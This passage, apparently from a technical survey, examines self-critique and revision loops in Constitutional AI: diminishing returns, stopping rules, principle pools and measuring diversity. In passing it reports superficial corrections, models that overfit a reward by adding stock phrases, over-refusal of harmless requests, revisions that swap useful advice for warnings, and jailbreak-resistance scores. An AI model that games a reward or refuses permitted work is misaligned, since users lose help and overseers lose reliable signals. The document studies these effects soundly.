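If this pattern is common, some of the slow improvement over several rounds could come from harmless additions diluting the harmful content. A classifier scores the whole text, so each added harmless sentence could lower the score a little even if nothing is removed. The example is imperfect, because a news report that quotes an insult doesn't itself insult anyone, and deleting the quotation would make the report less informative. But adding a paragraph of disapproval to the end of a weapon recipe would leave the harm untouched. A written critique doesn't necessarily prevent such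 additions, as the warnings that Llama-3.1 added in Chacón Menke and Tan's experiments show.

The second argument that the correction is superficial comes from the model's internal activations. With correction instructions, the reading on a toxicity probe fell only from about 1.03 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 2. On multiple-choice questions about bias, activations in the parts of the network that other researchers associate with stored knowledge even moved toward bias after the first round. Liu and colleagues conclude that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to a better answer without reducing the immorality in its internal states.

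This argument is weaker than the one from the text. A model has to represent a toxic sentence to revise it, so its activations should contain signs of toxicity even when the revision is good. The paper also reports that when the researchers put the correct answer into the instruction, the model answered every question correctly, but the probe still detected bias. So the probe may have been responding to the subject of the question as much as to what the model was inclined to say.

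Later work answers only part of the objection. In the 2025 paper on convergence, Liu and colleagues accept that self-correction is superficial and try to explain why it still works. They present their results as support for that hypothesis, since a model that relies only on knowledge from its training may be reproducing patterns of polite correction in the training data. Lee and colleagues partly answer the claim about internal states. The change in activations may be small, but adding it to a model changes what the model writes.

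Neither paper reports how often the toxic phrase survives revision. The example from Lee and colleagues suggests that a toxicity score can't replace this count. The model rewrote its continuation instead of adding to it, and the score dropped from 0.975 to 0.001, but the revised sentence still begins with someone punching a victim in the head. Researchers could mark the harmful passages in each first answer and check which remain after every round, to see whether later rounds remove any of them or only soften the surrounding text.

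## When do further rounds stop helping or make answers worse?

Further rounds usually add little after the first two or three. They can make an answer worse if the model changes parts that were already right, or if repeated instructions make it keep revising in one direction after the answer has changed enough. Rounds keep helping for longer when each one adds new information about what is still wrong.

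### Early results on three tasks

Madaan and colleagues published round-by-round scores for *SELF-REFINE* in 2023, averaged over GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Task | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Gain in each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code optimization | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 | +5.0, +0.9, +0.9 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 | +1.0, +1.2, +0.7 |
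| Sentences with 20 to 30 required concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 | +11.3, +6.4, +3.0 |

The gains shrank with every round only in the task of writing sentences with required concepts, though Madaan and colleagues describe the results as a pattern of diminishing returns. Code optimization made about three quarters of its total gain in the first round and the same small gain in each of the next two. Sentiment reversal improved most in the second round. The sentiment scores are also hard to interpret, because the same three models' first answers average 33.9 here but 8.0 in the paper's main results. The two figures may come from different comparisons.

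Scores on the sentence-writing task probably kept improving because the model could identify which concepts were still missing, so each round had something specific to fix. Longer sentences also tend to score higher on this task.

Scores can also fall between rounds. For example, a new acronym may be easier to pronounce than the previous one but less relevant. For tasks like this, the model rated several qualities separately, and the pipeline used the ratings to choose an output instead of always returning the final one.

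### Knowing the standard and knowing what failed

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model needs to know to keep improving. It has 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist averaging about ten yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. Each model gave a first answer and could revise it up to four times.

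Without feedback, 20 of the 34 models ended 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points below their starting scores. The other 14, including nine of the 11 proprietary reasoning models, gained 0.1 to 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, at 31.3%.

Lee and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In one, the model saw the whole checklist but had to work out which items its answer failed. In the other, it received a list of the failed items after each turn. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

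| Model | What it saw | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing new | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed items | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Nothing new | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Whole checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 48.2 |
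| Llama-3.1-70B | Failed items | 4.7 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

At the first revision, the whole checklist helped about as much as the list of failed items, but it helped less in later revisions. The checklist was the same at every turn, so most of its effect came at the first revision, and Llama's score fell slightly after the third turn. The list of failed items changed as GPT-4.1 marked each new answer, which gave the revising model something new to work on.

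A pipeline that writes its own critique is closer to the checklist condition, because the model has a principle to check against but must find the remaining faults itself. If its critiques were as accurate as GPT-4.1's marking, answers could improve over several rounds. If it approves faulty answers, as ChatGPT did with most of its mathematics solutions, later rounds have few identified faults to correct.

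Two features of the test probably exaggerate the value of feedback. Many of the checklists came from reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution, unlike a general principle about harm. GPT-4.1 provided both the feedback and the final score, so a revision that satisfied one of its mistaken judgments would count as an improvement. The newest models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones may find more of their own mistakes.

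### A second attempt by models and by people

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared how models and people revise answers. In the first pass, a model or person answers a question. In the second, they see the question again with an earlier answer and a short explanation, and decide whether to keep or change that answer without being told whether it was right.

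Five models and a group of crowdworkers did this for 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions and 908 film reviews. For each review, they had to guess the reviewer's rating from 1 to 10. The error in the table is the average squared difference from the true rating, so lower is better.

| Reviser | Review error, first pass | Review error, second pass | Mathematics, first pass | Mathematics, second pass |
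| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 1.764 | 1.855 | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 | 2.242 | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 | 2.058 | 82.9% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 | 2.021 | 80.1% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 | 1.937 | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| People, on average | 2.431 | 1.997 | 83.0% | 88.0% |

All five models' errors in rating reviews rose, by 5.1% to 29.2%. Their mathematics scores hardly changed, while people improved at both tasks. Mathematics is the fairer comparison between models and people, because people began the review task with much larger errors and had more room to improve. Even people's second ratings were less accurate than the first ratings of four of the five models.

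The wording of the second prompt accounts for part of the models' loss of accuracy. It presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, asked the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement was not required. Tao and colleagues repeated the review task with a prompt that asked for a change only if the model found a specific error. The models then revised much less often and lost less accuracy, but still lost some. A critique request that asks for specific ways an answer is harmful may also lead to needless revisions, because its wording implies that the answer is harmful.

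In mathematics, the models did have some ability to detect errors. They changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. This may not be enough for a net gain, because changing a right multiple-choice answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong one only sometimes makes it right. If a model gets 80% of its answers right and corrects a third of the wrong answers it changes, it would have to change wrong answers 12 times as often as right ones to break even.

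Tao and colleagues then extended the mathematics test to five passes, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The model revised its own latest answer, saw two of its own independent answers, or saw an answer from the other model. In all three versions, gains came largely from one step and were close to zero afterwards. A temporary gain appeared only when the answer came from the stronger model. In the two-pass test, the newer GPT-5-mini lost 0.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 1.1.

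### Can a model learn anything from its own answer?

To compare the two tasks on one scale, Tao and colleagues measured the fall in cross-entropy to the correct answer. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p, its cross-entropy is −log₂ p, so the gain from a revision is

gain = log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities before and after. They estimated each probability from ten runs. Going from five correct runs in ten to eight would be a gain of 0.68 bits. For the ratings, they used half the logarithm of the ratio between the two errors. By that formula, Claude lost about 0.18 bits on the reviews and people gained about 0.14. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this only restates accuracy and squared error in another unit, so it adds no evidence of its own.

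They explain the results by arguing that conditioning on its own answer gives a model no outside information, and so can't reduce its uncertainty about the correct answer. The underlying idea is sound, since the model's first answer contains no facts about the solution that weren't already available from the question and the model's training.

But a model can fail to use the information it has. A mathematics question usually contains enough information to determine the answer, but the model may calculate it incorrectly. Checking the work by another method can reveal the mistake without any new facts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether revision helps.

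Revision did help in some experiments. On a third task, 250 questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.8% when it revised its answers and 53.0% when it answered afresh. The difference is only four or five questions, but over ten runs it was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002), although the paper's text reports no significant gain anywhere. In *REFINEBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points in law without any feedback.

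Even a little outside information improved results more reliably. When Tao and colleagues told the models whether each mathematics answer was right or wrong, all five scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than when they revised unaided. Much of the gain came from leaving right answers unchanged. Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 clearly corrected wrong answers more often than they would have by guessing among the other three options.

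### Why harmlessness is different

In *Constitutional AI*, the model writes its first answer without seeing the revision instruction, so for harmlessness the instruction is itself new information. The first round therefore resembles a first revision with a checklist, and by this argument it should produce a large gain. A later round adds new information only if the principle sampled for it names different harms.

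Later rounds still helped slightly in the toxicity experiments, although the argument, taken strictly, implies that repeating an instruction should bring no gain. This may be because a harmful request has many harmless answers, while a multiple-choice question has only one right answer. Rewriting with an instruction to avoid harm will rarely make a harmless answer harmful, and it gives the model another chance to fix a harmful one. Repeated attempts can therefore reduce harm even if the model gets no new information between them, though each one may also remove useful content.

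### Rewriting until the text settles

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at how much the text changes from round to round. They had GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched off, rewrite 50 machine-learning conference abstracts ten times each. They prompted it to make the writing clearer and more concise while keeping the technical content the same.

The size of each change is the edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, the average change fell from 5.9% in the first rewrite to 0.03% in the tenth. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rewrites on average.

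At the default temperature, the average change followed a curve close to

change ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

where t is 0 for the first rewrite. The first term shrinks by about 60% with each rewrite, and the second represents small edits that continue indefinitely. The curve gives a change of about 6.6% in the first rewrite, 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third.

Wu and colleagues interpret this as movement towards text the model prefers. That text may not be the best, because a model can stop changing an answer that still contains a mistake it hasn't detected. Different answers may also become more alike if the model revises them towards the same preferred style.

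There were signs that the abstracts improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first rewrite and tenth rewrite of ten abstracts and chose the tenth every time. But these abstracts came from the temperature-0 runs, and most had stopped changing long before the tenth rewrite. The result therefore suggests that a few rewrites were better than one, but it doesn't show that ten were better than three. No people judged the abstracts, and Gemini may favor the kind of prose that the rewriting model produces.

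The prompt also encouraged the text to settle by telling GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences unchanged and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Tao and colleagues' main prompt invited disagreement, which may be one reason their models made harmful changes.

### More complete but less precise

In *GIER*, Dewri (2025) gave models short descriptions of possible faults, similar to the critique half of a principle. In each round, the model rated its answer against every description, explained the ratings and revised. The results below are for GPT-4.1, which completed five rounds on 100 examples of each task.

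In SciFact, the model explains why a scientific abstract supports or refutes a claim, and recall is the share of the known lines of evidence that the explanation covers. In PrivacyQA, the model picks the sentences of a privacy policy that answer a question. Recall is the share of the correct sentences that it picks, and precision is the share of its picks that are correct. The last row combines average precision (P) and average recall (R) into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high.

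| Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciFact recall | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| PrivacyQA recall | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| PrivacyQA precision | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| PrivacyQA F1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

SciFact recall rose for three rounds and then leveled off. In PrivacyQA, recall rose in every round while precision fell, so the fifth round is best for finding every relevant sentence and the first answer is best for leaving out irrelevant ones. The model also got worse at recognizing questions that the policies didn't answer. It treated 21 of 50 such questions as answerable before revision and 33 after five rounds.

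One of the two fault descriptions for PrivacyQA was that the selection leaves out relevant information. When Dewri removed this description, final precision was 36% higher and recall 49% lower. Removing the other description, which warned against straying into other topics, changed much less. The model seems to have kept adding to the selection for completeness even after precision had fallen a lot. A harmlessness instruction can similarly push revisions in one direction, with useful content lost as a result.

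Dewri also ran a version that dropped the ratings and explanations but kept the same fault descriptions, in effect direct revision with the principle in place. On PrivacyQA, it finished with a precision of about 0.70 and a recall of about 0.55, giving an F1 score of about 0.62, slightly better than the 0.59 with written analysis. On SciFact, direct revision lowered recall by 8%. The written analysis apparently pushed GPT-4.1 towards completeness, which helped when it needed more evidence and hurt when it needed to be selective.

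### Rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed cap on the number of rounds. In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, Park (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B revise answers to meet requirements on format, length and content. Quality stopped rising after about three rounds while processing time kept growing, so Park set the cap at three. For a pipeline that repeats one detailed harmlessness instruction, the toxicity results would support a cap of one.

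Letting the model decide when to stop is less reliable. The models in *REFINEBENCH* could stop whenever they judged their answer complete, and on average they stopped around the third or fourth turn. But even the best model met every item on the checklist for less than a third of the problems. Models that continued for longer tended to score lower.

A program can instead stop the loop when the text barely changes. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the edit distance is below 2% and the word count changes by less than 3%, twice in a row. This rule saves computation but doesn't check quality:

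- A harmful answer that the model leaves alone will also meet it.
- Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character, so the rule can treat an important correction as no change.
- If each round draws a new principle, a small edit may show only that the answer already suited that principle, as in the second round of the grocery-store sample.

Stopping when a score changes by less than a set threshold avoids some of these problems, provided the threshold is larger than the score's random variation. That variation was considerable in Bilal and colleagues' mathematics runs.

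The pipeline can also score the answer from every round and keep the best one instead of the last. Suppose a user asks a medical question, and the first answer is useful but includes one dangerous suggestion. The table gives invented scores from two preference models, one trained on harmlessness comparisons and the other on both harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons.

| Round | Harmlessness score | Mixed score |
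| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The first revision removes the dangerous suggestion, and the second improves the wording. The third and fourth replace useful advice with warnings. Round 2 has the highest mixed score, and the model predicts that people would prefer it to round 4 about 67% of the time. A pipeline that always returns the fourth revision would therefore give the user a worse answer. Stopping once the mixed score rises by less than 0.2 would end the loop after round 2, with five generation calls instead of nine if each round includes a critique. Scoring all four rounds and keeping the best would find the same answer using all nine calls, but it would also catch a late improvement on another prompt.

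Round 4 is the best round by harmlessness score alone. Keeping the best-scoring round therefore helps only if the score also measures what revision can make worse.

A developer who trains a model on the revisions faces the same choice. Bai and colleagues used the revisions from all four rounds. Park used only examples whose final revision scored higher than the first answer, which left 11,686 of 30,000. A developer could go further and keep only the best-scoring revision for each prompt. But any filter based on scores favors answers whose scores are too high, and the trained model may learn to produce more of them.

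## Does drawing from more principles make revisions more harmless or more diverse?

Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles in the pool had no significant effect on harmlessness. The effect on the diversity of revisions is less clear, because they give two different accounts of it and didn't measure it.

The paper plots harmlessness scores for pools of different sizes, but its text doesn't list the sizes, the scores or a margin of error. The result therefore rules out a large effect but doesn't quantify how small the effect is.

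### Why a larger pool might leave the score unchanged

Many of the 16 principles are nearly the same. One revision instruction is to "remove any and all harmful, unethical, dangerous, or illegal content", and another is to "remove any and all harmful, unethical, racist, toxic, dangerous, and illegal content", which adds only racism and toxicity. Nine of the 16 revision instructions are to avoid or remove harmful content in general. A pipeline that draws four times from the full pool will draw at least one of those nine for 96% of prompts, so for most prompts, drawing from all 16 is not very different from repeating one general instruction.

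The averages also work against any effect in the first round, where most of the harm disappears. Let sᵢ be the average score of first revisions made with principle i. With a pool of k principles, the average score after one round is

(1/k) × (the sum of sᵢ over the principles in the pool)

A larger pool can't score higher on this measure than its best principle would alone. If an experimenter picks the smaller pools at random from the 16, the expected score is the same at every pool size. Any difference after one round would depend on which principles were in the small pools.

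Suppose the nine general principles each give an average score of 2.0 and the other seven give 1.6. The full pool then averages about 1.8. Going from one principle to all 16 would lower the score by almost 0.2 if the single principle was general, and raise it by slightly more than 0.2 if it was narrow. A developer who doesn't know which principles work best could still prefer the larger pool, because it avoids relying on one principle that may be a bad choice.

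A larger pool could raise the average in later rounds, when a new principle may help the model remove a harm that it missed earlier. But with random sampling, each principle comes up at least once in four rounds for only 23% of prompts. If 5% of red-team prompts led to gender bias, only about 1% of all prompts would both need the principle about misogyny and draw it. Even if the principle raised the score by a full point on those prompts, the overall average would rise by about 0.01. Choosing principles to suit the prompt, as in *Statutory AI*, would make a narrow principle much more useful.

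### Two accounts of diversity

Bai and colleagues report in the figure's caption that using more principles improved the diversity of revised responses. In the accompanying section, they say they expect more diverse behavior but did not study this quantitatively.

They may have noticed more variety when they read samples, which would make both statements true. But the caption alone suggests that diversity was measured. The paper has no diversity score for any pool size, so the section's more cautious statement describes the evidence better.

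They wanted diversity because of the reinforcement learning stage that follows. The model answers a prompt, a preference model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can only reward answers the model produces, so a model that flatly refuses every question about theft can't learn that a refusal that mentions food banks would score higher. Researchers call the search for higher-scoring answers exploration.

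This stage used about 674,000 red-team prompts. If the model wrote one answer to each, a kind of answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 674 times, while one with a probability of one in ten million would have about a 7% chance of appearing at all. This calculation simplifies the process, because rewarding one kind of answer can gradually make similar kinds more common. Still, fine-tuning on revisions that include many kinds of harmless answer would give reinforcement learning more kinds of answer to reward.

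Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, report a result that fits this argument. They trained preference models to recognize statements expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, for example. Each training example was a pair of answers to the same question, which a language model compared using a written principle. With the same questions and principles, pairs generated by a model with 6.4 billion parameters led to better preference models than pairs generated by a 22B or 175B model.

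Kundu and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's answers may have been more diverse. A preference model learns little from comparing two nearly identical answers. But the smaller model may also have differed in other ways, such as making undesirable statements more often. The experiment also tested how to train a preference model, whereas the exploration argument is about the model that learns from the preference model's scores.

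Varied revisions don't guarantee that the final model's responses will be varied. When Bai and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for too long, models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to most red-team prompts. These models had started from SL-CAI, so whatever variety it had learned from the revisions did not prevent this.

### What random sampling provides

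Random sampling does make the instructions diverse. With m equally likely principles and four independent draws, the number of possible sequences is m⁴, and the average number of different principles per prompt is

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)⁴)

The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that a given principle comes up at least once. The probability that all four draws differ is (m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/m³.

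| Principles in the pool | Possible sequences over four rounds | Average number of different principles per prompt | Prompts with four different principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.88 | 0% |
| 4 | 256 | 2.73 | 9% |
| 8 | 4,096 | 3.31 | 41% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 3.64 | 67% |

Doubling the pool from eight to 16 principles multiplies the number of possible sequences by 16 but raises the average number of distinct principles used per prompt by only 0.33. With 182,831 red-team prompts, each of the 65,536 sequences is used fewer than three times on average.

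These are counts of instructions, and different instructions can lead to the same answer. In the grocery-store sample, the four critiques ranged from approval to a worry about young children, yet all four revisions open by condemning theft and then suggest assistance programs or food banks. Some of that similarity arises because each revision rewrites the one before. A fair test would start from the same first answer many times, draw a new sequence of principles each time and compare the final revisions.

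The wording of the principles also limits how much variety they can add. Eleven of the 16 revision instructions cover only what to remove or avoid. The other five specify a particular kind of content or tone: moving the conversation in a positive direction, politely addressing the user's harmful assumptions (in two versions), suiting the answer to children, and writing as a sensitive friend or therapist would. These seem more likely to produce a new kind of answer, though a later round can remove what they add.

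Revisions also vary because the prompts differ and because sampling at temperature 1 gives different answers to the same prompt under the same principle. To credit the pool of principles with greater diversity, an experimenter has to show that it adds variety beyond these two sources.

### Measuring diversity with entropy

One standard measure starts by grouping similar answers into clusters. If a share pₖ of the answers falls into cluster k, the entropy in bits is

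H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when all the answers are in one cluster and highest when they are spread evenly across clusters. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy, H, gives an effective number of clusters, which is easier to interpret. For example, answers split evenly among four clusters have an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4.

Suppose a model revises its answer to the grocery-store question 100 times with a pool of one principle and 100 times with a pool of 16. The counts below are invented.

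| Kind of revision | Pool of 1 | Pool of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain refusal | 80 | 40 |
| Refusal that mentions food banks | 15 | 30 |
| Refusal that explains the harm to shop staff | 5 | 20 |
| Question about the user's circumstances | 0 | 10 |
| Entropy | 0.88 bits | 1.85 bits |
| Effective number of kinds | 1.8 | 3.6 |

By this measure, the larger pool doubles the variety. But the result depends on how finely the experimenter divides the answers. If the experimenter sorts them only by whether they avoid helping with theft, all 200 belong to one cluster, and both pools have an entropy of zero. If any difference in wording creates a new cluster, each pool probably produces 100 clusters, and both have an entropy of 6.64 bits. The difference between the pools shows up only at a level of detail between these extremes.

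An experimenter should calculate entropy for each prompt and then average, because answers to different questions would differ even if the pool had no effect. The methods being compared should also have equal numbers of revisions, since a larger sample tends to include more of the rare kinds. The revisions should be similarly harmless too, because a method that left the shoplifting tips in a fifth of its answers would gain a cluster and look more diverse.

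For the first revision of a given answer, drawing from several equally likely principles produces at least as much entropy as the average of those principles used alone. Suppose that two principles each split their revisions 80 to 20 between two kinds of answer, which is an entropy of 0.72 bits. If both favor the same kind, mixing them leaves the entropy at 0.72 bits. If they favor opposite kinds, the mixture is split 50 to 50 and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Since the mixture is guaranteed to be at least as diverse as the average single principle, an experiment has to show how large the increase is and whether the mixture also beats the single principle that gives the most varied answers.

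### When do two answers count as the same?

Clustering requires a rule for deciding whether two answers are equivalent. Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, tested three such rules on biological hypotheses. Their system proposes explanations for unexpected experimental findings, each a causal chain from an initiating event to the finding.

They compared these rules:

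- **Word overlap:** two hypotheses count as the same if they share enough words, with rare words counting for more.
- **Embeddings:** a model turns each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two hypotheses count as the same if their lists are similar enough.
- **A language model as judge:** the judge reads both hypotheses and decides, following written criteria, whether they describe the same mechanism.

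No one knew the right answer for pairs of hypotheses from the system, so Byun and colleagues made pairs with known answers by either rewording a hypothesis or replacing one step in its causal chain. The table gives the share of pairs that each rule classified as different.

| Edit | Word overlap | Embeddings | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New wording for the explanation only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
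| New wording for the explanation and the chain | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different initiating event | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Different middle step | 0% | 0% | 13% |

All three rules correctly ignored changes in wording. But word overlap and embeddings missed nearly every change to the initiating event, because most of the text stayed the same. Revisions could easily have a similar problem. Two long refusals that differ only in whether they mention food banks share most of their words, so an embedding rule might put them in one cluster.

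The judge's decisions depended heavily on its instructions. It classified 38% of the pairs with different initiating events as different when given no criteria, 83% when given the full criteria, and 96% when it also had to assess the initiating event, the route and the outcome in turn. Two teams could therefore use the same judge with different instructions on the same answers and report very different levels of diversity.

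The rules agreed more often on ordinary pairs of hypotheses from the system, where any two gave the same verdict 85% to 89% of the time. Their disagreements were concentrated on pairs that differ in one important respect. Principles that overlap as much as these 16 may produce many such pairs, so the choice of rule could determine the result.

### One round of critique already makes runs diverge

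Byun and colleagues also used the judge to measure the effect of critique. They started from the same opening hypotheses and ran the rest of the system with zero, one or five rounds of critique. They repeated each setting five times for each of four experimental findings, for 60 runs in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the proposer and the critic.

They define divergence as the share of matched hypotheses that the judge considers to be different mechanisms. Since two runs with the same settings can also differ, they subtract that background variation:

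extra divergence = divergence between runs with different numbers of rounds − average divergence between runs with the same number

Going from zero rounds to one increased divergence by 34.5 percentage points, while going from one to five added only 1.3 points, which is well within chance variation. The pattern held with two other judge models.

The background figures are more relevant to the principle pool. Without critique, repeated runs always ended with the same mechanisms. With one round of critique, two runs with the same settings and starting point differed on 58% to 76% of hypotheses, depending on the finding, and on 67% on average over the four findings. With the subtracted background added back to the extra divergence, runs with one round differed from runs without critique on about 68% of hypotheses. Two runs with critique therefore differed from each other about as much as they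 differed from a run without it. The critique seems to have changed the hypotheses in many different ways instead of moving them all towards the same improved version.

Hypotheses may have kept changing after the first round despite the small figure for later rounds, because runs with one round already differed so much from each other that further changes could go undetected. The study also can't show whether any of the changes were improvements, because nobody knew the true mechanisms.

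Biological hypotheses leave more room for variety than refusals do, so the study's percentages won't carry over to harmlessness. But the study does suggest that a test of the principle pool would need repeated revisions under one principle as a baseline. If those already vary widely, much of the variety in a pool of 16 may have nothing to do with the number of principles. Comparing direct and critiqued revisions under one principle would also show whether the critique itself adds diversity, a possible benefit that a harmlessness score doesn't measure.

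### Sampling principles to label preferences

The nearest evidence on the number of principles comes from other stages of training, so it bears on revision only indirectly. After training SL-CAI, Bai and colleagues had it write a pair of answers to each of the same red-team prompts. A language model then chose the less harmful answer in each pair, following one principle drawn at random from a separate set of 16. They report that sampling principles made the resulting preference model notably more robust than using one principle for every label, but they describe this as a qualitative finding and give no measurement.

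Using several principles may well help more with labels than with revisions, because a preference model averages over the labels it learns from. Suppose one principle gives answer A a 90% chance of being the better one and another gives it 50%. A preference model trained on many such comparisons ends up near 70%, and the quirks of individual principles partly cancel. Revisions don't average like this. If one principle produces a stern refusal and another a gentle one, the training data contain both, and SL-CAI learns to write each some of the time. Sampling principles can therefore make a preference model steadier and revisions more varied, but evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other.

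Kundu and colleagues also drew one principle at random for each comparison. They suggest that averaging the judgments from all the principles might give better data, but leave this to future work because it would take many more judgments, about 879,000 for their main set of nine principles and 97,706 questions. The improvement might be modest, because they trained on probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and the standard loss for such training is linear in the label. A randomly drawn principle therefore gives the same expected loss as the average over all nine, with more noise, which a large dataset reduces.

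Their main experiment changed what the principles covered. One preference model was trained with principles about five specific traits, four for each trait, and another with the nine general ones, which are all versions of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity. Both used the same questions and pairs of answers. The specific principles worked slightly better for detecting the traits they named and closely related ones, while the general principles worked better on two broader tests, one of which measured only harmlessness.

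The nine general principles appeared effective at detecting the traits only in the largest preference model, with 175 billion parameters, although smaller ones learned to recognize ordinary harm fairly well. If revision works similarly, narrow principles may matter most for small models and for unusual harms.

### Fifteen principles against 58

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences chosen according to written principles, with no revision stage. One version used 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution, and the other used 15 of those 58. Both learned from the same 11,230 conversations, and the pipeline drew principles at random.

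To choose the 15, Kyrychenko and colleagues treated principles as related if the answers selected under them were correlated. They then removed redundant principles and kept those that were strongly connected to a stable group. In a larger analysis of 185 principles from several sources, the same method found only six groups.

| Test | 58 principles | 15 principles | Before this training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
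| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |
| Resisting misuse (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Grade-school mathematics (higher is better) | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |

The model trained with the smaller set was clearly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but the other differences were small. The paper reports only one trained model for each set, so even the jailbreak result might not hold up in another run. The safest reading is that 43 of the 58 principles added little on these tests.

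Kyrychenko and colleagues checked whether the trained models followed the principles. For each of the 58 principles, another Llama model compared answers from the trained and original models and picked the one that fitted the principle better. The model trained with 58 principles won 45.5% of these comparisons and the model trained with 15 won 45.9%, where 50% would mean no change. On average, neither set made the model follow the principles more closely, even though both improved its safety scores. The trained models did best on narrow prohibitions, such as being less aggressive or avoiding medical advice, and worst on broad aims, such as putting humanity first.

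The 15 principles were also carefully selected, and a random 15 might have left out whole groups of principles and done worse. The comparison therefore suggests that redundant principles can be removed, but not that the number of principles is unimportant in general. The same method could be applied to the 16 revision principles by checking which ones produce similar revisions of the same answers.

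### When more principles stop helping

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, varied the number of principles over a wider range. They had language models read people's choices between pairs of answers and propose principles that might explain those choices, then tested how well the principles predicted other choices. Each principle counted as a vote for one answer or as an abstention, and the majority vote was the prediction.

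With an improved method of writing principles, accuracy rose little beyond 20 to 30 principles. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by the public, it fell after that point because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. This pattern arose partly because Clifford and colleagues added the principle that most improved accuracy on the training data at each step, so later additions were bound to be less useful.

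The threshold doesn't apply to a revision pool, because each round uses a single principle and there is no vote. A weak principle in a pool of 16 affects, on average, one round in 16. It can still make the final revision worse if it is drawn in the last round, as the grocery-store sample suggests, but adding a few poor principles to the pool would lower the average quality of revisions only gradually.

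The voting results are more relevant to pipelines that put several principles in one prompt, because a model then has to resolve conflicts between them. Clifford and colleagues compared the majority vote with the choices of a language model that was given the whole list. The two agreed on only 73.4% of choices with the original method of writing principles, and on 78.4% with the improved method. The list doesn't determine the choice, because it doesn't specify which principle should prevail. A refiner with 16 principles in its prompt would have the same problem, so its revisions would depend on how it weighs the principles as well as on how many it has.

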